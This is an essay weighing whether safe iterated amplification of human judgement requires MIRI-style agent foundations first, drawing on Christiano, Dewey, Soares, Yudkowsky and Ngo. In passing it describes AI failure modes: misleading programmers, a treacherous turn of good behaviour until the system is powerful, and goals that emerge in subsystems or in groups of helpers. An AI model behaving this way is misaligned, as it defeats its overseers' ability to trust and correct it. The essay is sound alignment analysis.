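# Does safe amplification of human judgement need a formal theory of agency first?

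## Iterated assistance, agent foundations and what "must come first" could mean

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems to do work that no person could do, or even judge, alone. A human overseer answers questions with help from several copies of an AI model, and a new model learns to reproduce the group's answers. The overseer then starts again with copies of the new model. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who devised the method, hopes that repeating this process will produce a system that is far more capable than its overseer but that the overseer can still trust. Agent foundations is a body of mathematical research, much of it from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, on what it means for an agent to reason, decide and act well when it is part of the world it reasons about.

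People who favour agent foundations have often held that attempts to build very capable AI safely will fail, or will probably fail, unless the mathematics comes first. Christiano's method, amplification, does not require this mathematics first. It relies on one person's judgement and many helpers instead of the formula for good reasoning that a theory of agency would offer. Whether that is enough depends on the details of the iterative loop.

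### The loop

A model in training needs a signal of how well it is doing. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, start from tasks where that signal is hard to get. In Go, the rules determine who won, and a person can supply the right label for a photograph. But nobody can supply the right design for a city's transit system, and waiting ten years to see how a design turns out is far too slow. The usual substitute is a proxy such as user satisfaction, which a strong learner may raise by manipulating the users.

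Ajeya Cotra's 2018 summary of the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, describes the difficulty as a trade-off. If people reward a model for results, it may find strategies nobody had thought of, including some that are disastrous by the standards of the people who set the reward. Training it to imitate a person reduces that risk but also makes it less likely ever to surpass that person. The loop of distillation and amplification is an attempt to exceed human ability using only narrow, imitative training.

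Write H for the human and A[n] for the model after n rounds. The starting model, A[0], learns by imitating H on tasks that H can do unaided. H then takes on something harder, delegating parts of it to many copies of A[0]. Amplify(H, A[0]) is the name for this whole group, which is slow and expensive but makes better decisions than A[0] could. In the distillation step a single fast model, A[1], learns to reproduce what the group produces, and H goes back to work with copies of A[1]. In general:

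A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

H is a human being in every round; only the assistants change.

Cotra compares amplification to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Its neural network proposes moves, a search procedure runs the network repeatedly to find a better move than it first proposed, and the network then learns to predict what the search will choose. Go has a rule for who wins, but amplification has no such outside standard. Christiano and colleagues say the objective is implicit in how H coordinates the copies and combines their answers.

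### A worked example

Suppose a city wants to know which of two transit designs is better, a case that Christiano and colleagues sketch in an appendix. H can't consider the whole question at once, so H asks three copies of A[0] one smaller question each: which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with each. Say they report that the first design serves more riders, costs a fifth more, and has a tunnel under a flood plain. H weighs these facts, which also requires value judgements about how much a shorter commute is worth and how much flood risk is too much, and picks the second design.

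The training data for A[1] now includes the original question paired with H's final answer, without the three sub-questions, along with many other pairs made the same way. If training goes well, A[1] can deliver such a verdict in one pass, and H can use it as a component of something larger, perhaps a transport plan for a whole region. Christiano and colleagues note that the model may reach its answers by quite different means from the decomposition that taught it. They count this as a strength, because working through a problem in separate pieces is often inefficient. The drawback is that H could read the group's reasoning step by step, but the trained model provides no such record.

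They also ran the loop on five artificial tasks, one of which clearly shows the growth from round to round. The model gets a fixed shuffle of 64 items and must say where a given item ends up after k repetitions of the shuffle. The result of a single shuffle can be looked up directly. To find the result of 2k shuffles, the group asks for the result of k, and then for k more from there. So once the model has learned k = 2, the group can manage 4, and once the model has learned 4, the group can manage 8, and so on up to the limit of the task. On all five tasks the model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the procedure that splits questions, while ordinary training took tens of millions of solved examples.

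However, a hand-written program stood in for the human throughout. Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments do not show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, and in OpenAI's announcement of the work, Christiano and Amodei call their exploration so far preliminary. The experiments do establish that the loop can run stably with no outside objective when the method of splitting tasks is known and correct. They could hardly have tested safety, since a program for splitting up shuffles has no values that training could fail to preserve.

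### What each round has to achieve

In each round, the group has to do better than one copy of the model working alone, or the next model has nothing new to learn from it. The margin can be small. Christiano and colleagues would be content with ten agents who together do 10% better than one, since the next model starts from that level. Unlimited growth requires a much stronger assumption. Cotra's version is that there is a threshold of general ability above which a person with enough time, memory and similarly capable assistants could eventually solve any problem that any intelligence could solve, and that at least some human experts are above it. This conjecture could be false.

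Each round must also preserve alignment, meaning that the system must keep trying to do what H would want. Either half of the round can break this. A group of well-meaning assistants might together pursue something none of them intended, and the fast copy might lose part of what H cares about or acquire an aim of its own. Cotra lists preserving alignment in both steps among the properties that seem necessary for the scheme but are likely not sufficient.

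The case for safety therefore has the form of a mathematical induction: A[0] is aligned, and if A[n] is aligned then so is A[n+1], so every model in the sequence is aligned. In mathematics the inductive step holds exactly, but here it may hold only approximately. If each round preserved alignment with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance of alignment surviving fifty rounds would be 0.99^50, or about 0.6. This figure is only an illustration, because H might also catch and repair earlier errors. A[n+1] will also work on harder questions than A[n] ever faced, so the inductive step must ensure that it behaves well on those questions too.

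Christiano has never claimed to have closed these gaps. In *Prize for probable problems* he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed and wrote that it had "a huge number of possible problems and missing pieces".

### HCH, the limit of the loop

What would the loop arrive at if every step worked perfectly? Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a post he first published in January 2016, imagines a man called Hugh with a question-answering machine. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would answer if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult a copy of Hugh, and so on without end. The name is a recursive acronym: HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH". In the notation above, HCH is a fixed point of the amplification step, a system that further amplification leaves as it is:

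HCH = Amplify(H, HCH)

Nobody could build HCH. Hubinger (2020) points out in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that imitation reaches it only with unlimited training data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time. HCH is useful as a target. Even flawless training would produce bad answers if HCH's own answers would be bad. If they would be good, the remaining worry is how far a real model falls short of HCH or departs from it.

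The recursion ends only if the questions get smaller. A commenter on Christiano's post gives the example of a mathematician who cannot prove a conjecture but could prove it given three lemmas. He gives each lemma to a copy of himself, and each copy breaks its lemma into further lemmas for more copies, until eventually some copy gets a statement it can prove outright. The copies then pass their proofs back up. If every Hugh passes the question on unchanged, the recursion never ends and no one answers the question.

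That degenerate case also shows that the equation can have more than one solution. When H's whole policy is to ask the machine and repeat what it returns, the definition only requires that the machine's answer equal itself, so any answer satisfies it. Another commenter suggested that there could be a "universal answer" that brainwashes each Hugh who reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique definition unless the chain of questions ends, and that ruling out a bad solution takes work that no method does automatically. The definition of HCH is precise, but whether its answers are good depends on the person and on how that person divides questions and uses the answers to the parts.

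### What agent foundations studies

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out MIRI's technical agenda. The largest part of the agenda, highly reliable agent design (HRAD), is the search for complete and principled descriptions of good reasoning and decision-making, and covers four topics.

One is induction by an agent inside its world. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff gave an idealised theory of prediction in which the reasoner watches a stream of data from outside. It starts with every computable hypothesis about the source, gives more weight to simpler ones (a program ℓ bits long gets weight 2^−ℓ) and discards those that the data contradict. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use two characters to explain why this does not carry over to real agents. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, acts on it only through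 the controller, and can hold the entire game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store even one complete and correct hypothesis about it, which would have to include her own thinking. What she should do in place of Solomonoff's procedure is an open problem.

Decision theory, in MIRI's sense, is the problem of determining which available action is best when the agent is itself part of the environment. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent that wants money chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It should take the ten. But if it knows its own workings well enough to be certain that it will, taking the five has probability zero. When the agent tries to work out what would follow from taking the five, the ordinary formula for conditional probability, P(B|A) = P(A and B)/P(A), gives 0/0. Demski and Garrabrant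 also describe an agent that decides by searching for proofs about its own actions. Given enough time, it proves that taking the ten would leave it with nothing, and takes the five. Soares and Fallenstein prefer the case of an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Standard causal reasoning leads the agent to defect, even though the copy is bound to make the same choice. Amplification runs many copies of one model, so it somewhat resembles this case.

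Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. For example, suppose a ball goes into a box through one chute and can come out of either of two others, with an extremely complicated machine in between. Ordinary probability theory can model someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box. It can't model someone who has the full blueprint but still can't tell where the ball will come out, because tracing the mechanism would take too long. Soares and Fallenstein think that almost all practical reasoning involves this kind of uncertainty, including any attempt to predict what a piece of software will do.

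The remaining topic is reasoning about more powerful successors, which MIRI calls Vingean reflection after the writer Vernor Vinge. Existing methods might verify that a smart military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but it would be much harder to verify the behavior of an artificial general that has to invent strategies while running a whole war. If a designer could predict everything a successor would do, the successor would be no smarter than the designer, so confidence has to rest on a more abstract argument about how the successor reasons. A theorem of logic makes even this hard for agents that reason by formal proof, a difficulty MIRI calls the Löbian obstacle. Every round of amplification raises some version of the problem, since H ends each round with a model more capable than the last.

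The 2014 agenda also covered corrigibility (an AI's disposition to accept correction) and the learning of human values, both outside HRAD. Demski and Garrabrant later grouped successors, corrigibility and value learning under "robust delegation", and added the problem of keeping an agent's own parts from working against it.

The two programmes overlapped before they became rivals. In 2014 Christiano wrote a MIRI technical report on reasoning without logical omniscience. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda cites that report, and also his August 2014 blog post as a possible method for working out what a person would conclude with more information and more time to think. HCH grew out of the same interest, and Christiano called it the best way he then had of specifying a person's "enlightened judgment". The paper with the experiments followed in October 2018, a few months before *Embedded Agency*.

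### Three readings of "must come first"

*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) collected the reasons people had given for HRAD and found that its proponents had sometimes used several at once or left it unclear which they meant. The claim that theory must precede amplification is similarly unclear. It has at least three readings, and evidence relevant to one may be irrelevant to another.

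The strict claim is that safe amplification is impossible without the results of agent foundations. To support it, someone would have to show that every loop built without those results fails in some way, and explain why nothing else could prevent the failure. Examples of particular loops that went wrong would not be enough. A single safe loop built without the theory would refute the claim, but it would be hard to recognise. Success on toy tasks does not count, because the claim is about systems stronger than their overseers, and such a system is not safe merely because it has done no harm yet. The claim also depends on what counts as a result of agent foundations. Rice and Manheim describe a "deconfusion" case for HRAD, which holds that nobody can align advanced AI without becoming less confused about agency, whether or not a finished theory comes out of it. If any insight good enough to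 justify trust in a loop counts as a result, the strict claim is true by definition and empty. It has content only if those results are something like answers to the four problems above.

The practical claim is that safe amplification is possible without the theory, but people are unlikely to achieve it. No single example settles that. Evidence builds up slowly from how often overseers catch planted faults, whether a remedy that works on one model still works on a stronger one, and whether the theory would have helped anyone foresee the failures that occur. This reading seems closest to what MIRI's researchers believed. Soares and Fallenstein write that people are unlikely to be able to align systems built from poorly understood heuristics. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, a 2017 review for the Open Philanthropy Project, Daniel Dewey reported that MIRI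 reserved some probability for other approaches.

The ordering claim is that people should work out the theory before they rely on amplification, whether or not amplification could be made safe without it. Soares and Fallenstein come close to this claim when they grant that application has often preceded theory but argue that certain insights have to come first where mistakes can be fatal. Errors that are irreversible, or that stay hidden until the system is powerful, would support the claim, while errors that show up early and do little harm would weaken it, as would evidence that weak and fairly safe amplified systems can help produce the theory. Their agenda also allows that early AI systems might do part of the work if people can trust them enough.

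The ordering claim can hold even if the strict claim fails, because a builder who might succeed without the theory may still do better to wait for it. And if strong systems need the theory but weak amplified assistants can produce it in time, the strict claim is right even though builders don't have to finish the theory before relying on any amplification.

None of the three claims follows from the theory being useful for building safe AI, or even sufficient for it, since there may be other ways to build safe AI. Rice and Manheim's "precise specification" case is that a good enough theory would let people build at least one advanced AI that they understand and can trust. Even if that worked completely, a person working with layers of imitative assistants might be another safe design. Their weakest case, "incidental utility", is that HRAD sheds light on some things that matter for safety.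 For example, Wei Dai argues that decision theory helps people understand how an AI's flawed decision procedures could cause failures. Someone could fully accept this and still think amplification can go ahead without HRAD. Likewise, a serious flaw in amplification is not evidence for any of the three claims until someone shows that a theory of agency would fix it.

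## The general argument for theory first, and the estimates of its strength

The most general argument for theory first names no flaw in amplification. It is that people who cannot say what good reasoning is will make mistakes when they build something that reasons, whatever method they use. Daniel Dewey, who led the Open Philanthropy Project's work on technical AI safety, set the argument out in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. He and others had by then spent more than 100 hours trying to write a more detailed case for HRAD, partly in conversation with MIRI. None of the detailed versions seemed to him to capture MIRI's views well or to be very persuasive, so he fell back on a simpler one:

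1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact on the world, and with many plausible systems people will be unable to intervene once the system is capable enough.
2. Designers who lack a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design of an advanced AI system are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Designers without such a description are therefore likely to make enough mistakes to cause a catastrophe, and the right way to proceed is to find the description first.

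HRAD aims to produce a satisfying description in this sense, ideally with an explanation of why no other description will do. The description need not be efficient enough to run. Dewey suggests that it might look like an improved version of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that combines Solomonoff induction with planning and needs unlimited computing power.

The second premise applies to amplification even if amplification has no special weakness. H may reason well, but neither H nor the people who train the next model can say in general terms what makes the reasoning good. The same is true of nearly every other way of building AI, so we can't tell from the argument which part of the loop will go wrong.

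In an analogy that Rice and Manheim take from a 2018 piece by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, aligning AI without understanding agency would be like trying to reach the Moon without calculus, let alone Newtonian physics. People without calculus can make rockets that fly, but they can't work out before the launch where a craft aimed at the Moon will end up. Steam engines suggest the opposite lesson. They pumped water out of mines for about a century before anyone had a theory of thermodynamics, and their builders improved them largely by trial. The rocket is the better comparison only if failures with AI would be too harmful to learn from and if there is a compact theory of intelligence to be found. Much of the disagreement is about whether such a theory exists.

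### Soares's amendments

Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, replied in the comments on Dewey's review that this was a decent summary, but he rephrased the premise about minor mistakes to say that many choices that seem small early in the design process lead to systems that are extremely hard to align. His example is the decision by the designers of the C programming language, in the early 1970s, to mark the end of a piece of text with a null character instead of storing the length at the beginning. A program that copies the text into too small a space can then overwrite whatever lies next to that space. Decades later this was still a major source of security holes, because so much software depended on the original choice.

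Soares doesn't think AI code has to be bug-free or proven safe before anyone runs it. He expects that a serious flaw will most likely just stop the system from working. Another likely result is a system so obviously misaligned that its developers can see they must not deploy it. If a safety-conscious team's project failed, he thinks the most likely reasons would be that the team couldn't build advanced AI at all, or that it could easily tell its system was misaligned but couldn't work out how to fix it in a reasonable time.

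This claim is milder than the one Dewey wrote down, and easier to believe. But a team that knows it is stuck can still turn to theory at that point, unless the theory takes decades or a less careful rival goes ahead in the meantime. The claim that theory must come first therefore needs an assumption about time and competition that is not among the premises.

Dewey had taken the argument to be mainly about "unknown unknowns", failures that nobody can list in advance. Soares gave these less emphasis and described several kinds of failure that MIRI thought it could foresee. A system might steer towards extreme solutions that nobody intended. Its objective might match the intended one while the system is weak but diverge from it as the system gets stronger. A system that models what its programmers believe might also have an incentive to mislead them.

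Dewey asked which HRAD topic would deal with which of these failures. Soares answered that individual topics usually don't correspond simply to individual failures. MIRI works on logical uncertainty because any realistic reasoner has to cope with it, and because developers who understand how a system reasons about the world are more likely to ensure that its work serves their purposes. He expected the research to help generally with many failures. That is plausible but hard to check. All three failures could happen to an amplified system, and Soares doesn't explain how a result about logical uncertainty would prevent any of them.

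### How well the premises hold

Dewey accepts that advanced AI will have a huge impact and that some systems will reach a point after which nobody can intervene. He also agrees that people should be very worried about such a system unless they have a description of what it is doing that makes them confident it is aligned. He disagrees about what kind of description is good enough.

Dewey's alternative is a broad family of methods, based heavily on Christiano's writing, in which an AI learns to reason from human demonstrations and feedback. Most machine learning trains a system to produce good outputs and lets it find its own way of producing them, but these methods would train the reasoning itself. If people could become confident that a system reasons in ways they would approve of, it could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that humans had endorsed. Nobody would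 need a formal theory of those steps. Dewey thinks a system could also learn the rules of thumb and sanity checks that help people get by while they are unsure which theory of knowledge or decision is correct.

He even expects this approach to cope better with surprises than a formal one, because a formal approach depends on researchers noticing and solving every critical problem before they build the system. That conclusion seems hasty, since a person's sanity checks work on the kinds of situations that people meet, and amplification is meant to go beyond those. But his argument does show that the second premise needs support, because designers who don't know the general theory of reasoning can still avoid particular mistakes if they know where those mistakes come from.

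Christiano makes a similar point in replies that MIRI published alongside Yudkowsky's critique of amplification. He claims that misalignment results from specific optimisation pressures in a system, not that any system made of aligned parts is aligned. He aims to start with weak agents that lack those pressures, combine them without adding any, and repeat. If he is right about the cause, designers need a way to recognise harmful optimisation when it appears, and they might have that long before they have a complete account of good reasoning. He also says that if someone convinced him that informed oversight or reliable training was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. So he does think some problems have to be solved first, but they are different from the ones on MIRI's list.

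Christiano also objects more directly to the premise about minor mistakes, in a passage that Dewey quotes. He argues that even a very vague understanding of people is enough to guess that they would not approve of an AI killing its user. He pictures the correct interpretation of human preferences as the centre of a "massive crater" of interpretations that are good enough. An AI that starts anywhere in the crater will do things like ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating the answer, which leads it towards the centre over time. Designers therefore only need to start the AI somewhere in the crater, which is much easier than hitting the centre.

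If the crater exists, most small errors about what people want are harmless. Christiano allows that a mistake in the underlying framework could still lead to a bad outcome, and Soares's example of the null character in C is a mistake of that kind. The two could agree that an AI can be wrong about many details of human preferences and still be safe, and disagree only about how easy it is to get the framework wrong without noticing. Neither the crater nor the C example shows how often that happens.

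Dewey thinks that if a lack of theory exposes people to many unforeseen problems, some of those problems will probably turn up in weaker systems, and researchers who are thinking about advanced AI will notice that better theory would help. He is fairly sure that some failures will not appear early, including what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to do otherwise. But the general argument is about many different kinds of mistakes, and it would be odd if all of them stayed hidden until the end.

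### Dewey's estimates

Dewey gave about 20% credence to the idea that mature HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned AI around the time that any advanced AI becomes possible, if they had done relatively little other alignment research. His credence fell to around 10% if they had done a reasonable amount of other research, and he called this the figure that matters for decisions.

His starting point is low mainly because he thinks a complete, axiomatic theory is unlikely to apply to real systems. He had found no case of anyone using such a theory to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system. AIXI and Solomonoff induction, which are closely related to HRAD, have been around for years, but as far as he could see they had not been applicable to real systems. Two very accomplished machine learning researchers did tell him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration. He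 also suspects that the theory's concepts may be the wrong ones. It may be possible to describe a neural network that predicts its future inputs as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, but that description might not help someone who wants to know how the network could fail.

Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using, such as penalties for complexity and tree search. He thought the basic theories of Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better precedents. Another commenter questioned whether the theory has to be complete. Engineers who write programs in which several processes share data use temporal logic to state requirements, such as that every process that requests a resource will eventually get it. The logic is irrelevant to most of the program, but it helps them avoid a class of errors that people are bad at spotting. A theory of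 agency might help amplification in the same limited way, for example by stating one property that every round must preserve. Dewey found the comparison interesting. It weakens his objection to HRAD, but also the case for finishing HRAD first, because a partial theory would be enough.

Dewey's other reason was that few AI researchers had taken up the work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers to look at five HRAD papers, and tentatively concluded that the research had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical work. Dewey knew that this sort of evidence can mislead, because professional philosophers had mostly ignored MIRI's decision theory, which he was fairly sure was a significant step forward for philosophy. Still, he described the advisers' view as probably his biggest piece of evidence on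 the point. A commenter observed that the four advisers on the earlier MIRI grant all had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it. Christiano, one of the four, may well have known MIRI's work better than anyone outside MIRI, as another commenter said, but he had also developed the main alternative.

Wei Dai worried that amplification looked more promising partly because far fewer people had tried to criticise it. Christiano answered that many of amplification's problems, such as the unreliability of learned predictors, would come up in MIRI's programme too. He said researchers would do better to work on those problems than on decision theory or logical uncertainty.

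Dewey's figures are credences that a theory of agency would help a great deal, not probabilities that amplification needs one. A necessary theory can still fail to help if it arrives too late or does not apply to the systems people are building. Amplification is then unsafe, and nobody has anything better. His doubts about whether HRAD applies to real systems are therefore a good reason to spend less on it, but they are weak evidence against the strict claim that amplification needs a theory.

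He was about 75% confident that other research, especially on learning to reason from humans, is more promising than HRAD. This estimate is more relevant to the strict claim. He gave three reasons for not being more confident. His arguments were loose and little work had been done on the subject. It might be much harder to get far beyond human ability with learned rules of reasoning than with formally specified ones. And some parts of HRAD might turn out to be necessary for reliability.

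For the last of these, he named logical uncertainty and a "benign universal prior". A universal prior is the weighting of hypotheses from which Solomonoff's method starts. Some of those hypotheses may describe worlds containing intelligent agents with their own reasons to influence the predictions, and a benign prior is one that such agents could not exploit. If they could exploit a learning system in this way, training it on good human examples might not be enough. Dewey thought it unlikely that either topic would prove necessary, but he considered this the main way parts of HRAD could turn out to be prerequisites for learning from humans. This position is much narrower than the argument he started from, because it concerns two specific problems that someone could examine without settling what good reasoning is in general.

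He ended up favouring funding for some HRAD research, since few others would pay for it, and thought MIRI was then about the right size. He also warned that some of his views were very likely mistaken or badly calibrated.

### Principled and messy AI

A disagreement about what intelligence is like underlies these estimates. Rice and Manheim cite researcher Jessica Taylor's 2017 summary of Christiano's intuitions in support of the view that no precise theory of rationality exists. One of these intuitions is that the details of reasoning well may be "messy". Intelligence would then be like biology, where evolution explains a lot about living things but nobody can derive the workings of a liver from it.

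A principled AI would follow a procedure that its designers understand. The minimax rule for two-player games is a small example. It selects the move whose worst outcome is least bad, on the assumption that the opponent will always make the most damaging reply. Anyone can follow those steps and see why the program played as it did. A messy AI comes from a search, usually gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to reduce its errors. The result may play far better than a minimax program without anyone knowing how it chooses a move.

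People who favour principled AI object that messy methods let researchers make progress without becoming less confused. For example, researchers can train a network to guess which mathematical statements are true. The network then handles logical uncertainty somehow, but the researchers have learned nothing about how to do so. Christiano's side can answer that messy methods produce the most capable systems. On this view, safety researchers are a small part of the field and are unlikely to invent a better kind of AI than everyone else, so they should find a way to make the existing kind safe.

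A more specific version of the general argument concerns where in a system the reasoning happens. Designers understand top-level reasoning, while subsystem reasoning happens inside a part they don't understand. In AlphaGo, the tree search and the training procedure are at the top level, and whatever the neural network does to judge a position is in a subsystem. The argument is that the first AI systems powerful enough to change the course of history will be good at planning for consequences. Designers who have no theory of such planning won't be able to write it into the top level, so it will arise in a subsystem, with a more or less random goal. A system that powerful, with such a goal, would cause a catastrophe.

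This argument is better than the one about mistakes in general because each step is a claim about how AI systems develop, and each can be doubted. The first very powerful systems might plan well only within certain domains. Training might produce a goal reasonably close to the intended one. Or the part that designers understand might keep controlling the system, as seems to have happened in AlphaGo.

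The top level of an amplified system consists of H's questions, the way H combines the answers, and the training procedure. The distilled model is a subsystem, and after enough rounds it does most of the thinking. Christiano therefore grants that the powerful reasoning will happen in a part nobody fully understands. But he denies that this part's goal has to be random, because the model learns by reproducing the answers of a group whose aims people trust. On this version of the argument, whether a theory of agency is needed depends on what the model actually learns in training, which experiments can help to determine.

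### What the different arguments need

Rice and Manheim add a fourth case for HRAD to the three described earlier, and call it "prediction". It is the hope that a theory could be precise enough to forecast roughly what any agent will do, even one built by methods that nobody understands. To distinguish this from the precise specification case, they let P(x) mean that people can satisfactorily understand and predict how the AI system x will act. Precise specification needs a theory that makes P(x) true for at least one advanced system, which people can then build, while prediction needs a theory that makes P(x) true for every advanced system.

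That is a far more ambitious goal, and Rice and Manheim found no one at MIRI who defended HRAD on those grounds, though the researcher John Wentworth does. They suggest that some critics, perhaps including Dewey, were attacking this version when MIRI meant a different one. If so, part of Dewey's scepticism does not apply to MIRI's version, because a theory for building one safe system from scratch does not have to explain today's neural networks. Dewey's doubt that the theory would lead to a system someone could afford to run would still apply.

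They also write out the whole case for HRAD as a logical expression. With a letter for each part, it becomes:

M and (not L) and (D or (T and U) or R)

M means that AI safety matters, and L that research on making machine learning safe is promising. D means that even an imprecise theory of rationality would help to align advanced AI. T means that a precise theory exists, U that finding it would help with alignment, and R that a theory could predict the behaviour of arbitrary agents. Critics have attacked every term in the last bracket. Rohin Shah, for example, argues that MIRI's theories will always be too imprecise to support further layers of theory, and that too many such layers lie between HRAD and a working AI system.

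The important term for amplification is "not L". L includes amplification, so the expression can be true only if amplification and related methods are unpromising. The expression sets out when HRAD should have priority, but using it to show that amplification will fail assumes the conclusion. Dewey's numbered argument is less obviously circular, but it has the same gap. Its second premise is false if people can avoid serious mistakes by learning from human judgement, and whether they can is the question at issue.

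Rice and Manheim record two other objections, which concern the value of the research more than its necessity. Wei Dai has argued that HRAD could do harm by speeding up AI in general, and gave this as a reason he stopped doing decision theory research. Richard Ngo, a safety researcher, pointed out in 2020 that work on machine learning or cognitive psychology might also make people less confused about minds and agency, so HRAD might not be the best way to reduce that confusion.

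### The dispute in 2026

Ngo has since become one of the main advocates of agent foundations. He has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and in August 2026 he began publishing a critical history of the alignment field. In its second part, *What just happened?* (2026), he credits Christiano with taking seriously, earlier than most, the possibility of "prosaic" AGI, meaning general AI that people build without learning anything fundamentally new about the nature of intelligence. Ngo thinks events have borne this out so far. That is bad news for anyone who hoped to align AI by building it from first principles, which Ngo understands was once MIRI's plan.

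But he thinks both sides treated an understanding of intelligence as useful mainly for building an AI from scratch, and overlooked that people could also use it to align an AI that someone else had built without it. He thinks they missed this because they habitually thought of building and aligning as separate steps, whereas in practice developers apply alignment techniques throughout training. He is now excited about agent foundations as a way to help align AIs built without such an understanding.

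Ngo's proposal avoids Dewey's objection that advanced AI will probably not be designed according to MIRI's theories. It still faces another of Dewey's objections, because it depends on those theories explaining something about large neural networks, and Dewey looked for precedents for this and found none. In Rice and Manheim's terms, Ngo has moved some way from precise specification towards prediction, though a theory that covered neural networks would be enough for him. So far he has described a strategy but has not produced a result. If the strategy works, it would suit amplification well, because the distilled model is the sort of network he wants to understand. Theory could then also be developed alongside amplification and used when it is ready.

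*What just happened?* also criticises amplification. Ngo broadly agrees with Yudkowsky that the scheme hides the difficult part of the problem in the interactions between the helpers. He also argues that the research drifted from its justification. Christiano and others began training language models on people's ratings of their outputs, which they saw as a first step towards better methods of oversight, but in Ngo's view researchers mostly never took the next step. He knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI, and neither made much progress.

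This is one insider's account, and he is openly angry. If it is accurate, it lends some support to the practical claim, because people had a method that might have been safe and did not carry it through. But he attributes this to commercial pressure, prestige and reluctance to criticise employers, none of which a theory of agency would have removed.

Some people who helped create agent foundations are less hopeful about it than Ngo. One early contributor, whose work supplied the main result of a paper on cooperation between programs, wrote in reply to Ngo's series that he loves the field as mathematics and philosophy but doesn't think it has much connection to aligning the systems companies are building now. Another reader doubted that intelligence is simple enough for a theory like those in physics. Ngo replied that motion and life must also have looked too complicated for a simple theory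 before Newton and Darwin, but admitted that some subjects have stayed messy. Examples from history can't settle the question, because people forget the elegant theories that failed.

Researchers in the field also disagree about experiments. Some see little use for them because the powerful agents they want to understand don't exist yet. Critics answer that language models are already somewhat agentic and easy to test, and that a theory that doesn't apply to them is unlikely to apply to their successors. Dewey similarly suggested in 2017 that HRAD researchers could try to use their theory to find out how a system like AlphaGo might fail. He noted that AlphaGo faces a problem of logical uncertainty, because it has to estimate the results of game-tree calculations too long to carry out.

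The institutions behind this research are small, and some have changed direction. MIRI for a time kept its results private by default, out of concern that they might speed up AI development, and Yudkowsky has since argued in *Time* magazine for shutting down the most advanced AI work. A member of the research group ACS wrote in reply to *What just happened?* that in early 2023 his group saw several easy ways to make language models more capable but published none of them. Instead, it kept working on a theory of agents composed of other agents. This theory is probably the part of agent foundations closest to amplification, which needs one person and many copies of a model to act as a single trustworthy whole. He added that the group had trouble keeping people and getting funding.

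## Splitting a hard question among many small helpers

In the amplification step, one person and many copies of a model have to work as a trustworthy whole even though none of them sees the entire problem. The group might fail to solve the problem, but the more serious worry for safety is that it might solve it in pursuit of an aim that none of its members has.

### Inside one amplification step

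In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, H asks a fixed number of sub-questions one at a time and can use each answer in choosing the next. The record of one step is a list:

(Q, Q₁, A₁, ..., Qₖ, Aₖ, A)

Here Q is the original question, Q₁ to Qₖ are the sub-questions, A₁ to Aₖ are the copies' answers, and A is H's final answer.

Each copy receives its own sub-question but doesn't see Q or what H asked the other copies. In the transit example, the copy that estimates the cost of a tunnel doesn't need to know that anyone is comparing two designs. H sees every answer but may see little of the material behind it. A real question might come with a hundred-page design document that H has no time to read. H would then have to split the question into parts that depend on smaller and smaller pieces of the document, until a single fact can settle each one.

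H decides how to combine the answers. In the artificial tasks, a program played H's part and returned a question mark when the answers it received were inconsistent or inconclusive. With real questions, Christiano and colleagues hope the model will learn H's value judgements along with everything else. They also trained a second model to predict which sub-questions H would ask and how H would combine the answers, and this model replaced H in producing most of the training data. They expected it to need much less data than the main model because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers.

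The group splits the question only once in each round, because earlier rounds have trained the copies to answer their sub-questions in one pass. Without that training, every helper would have to split its own question among further helpers. If each question were split into five and this went on for ten levels, the bottom level would hold 5^10 questions, or nearly ten million. People who test decomposition without a trained model have to work through such a tree or cut it short.

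Christiano and colleagues expect such groups to outperform their members because human organisations often do. They think copies of a model should be easier to organise than people because the copies can work one after another. Each copy has also been trained only to answer the question it gets, so there are no office politics if that training worked.

### Why good parts need not make a good whole

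Christiano once described to Eliezer Yudkowsky a very large group of this kind, as it would be before training compressed it into a single model. People who each live for one day would route messages to one another, and none of them would understand the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and it is the main target of the critique MIRI published in 2018.

The name comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who speaks only English sits in a room and manipulates Chinese symbols by following written rules, and Chinese speakers outside receive sensible replies. Searle argued that the whole system doesn't understand Chinese because the man doesn't. Yudkowsky thinks a system can understand something that none of its parts understands. If so, a system's aims can also differ from those of its parts. The man may have a favourite dish, but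 he can't order it through his replies because he doesn't know which symbols refer to food. For the same reason, his good character can't affect what the replies bring about.

Yudkowsky concludes that a system made of aligned parts isn't automatically aligned. An agent's alignment normally applies to what the agent understands, so if the group understands something its members don't, the members can't apply their good intentions to it. Letting them break the rules whenever they thought it right wouldn't help, because they wouldn't know when to do so.

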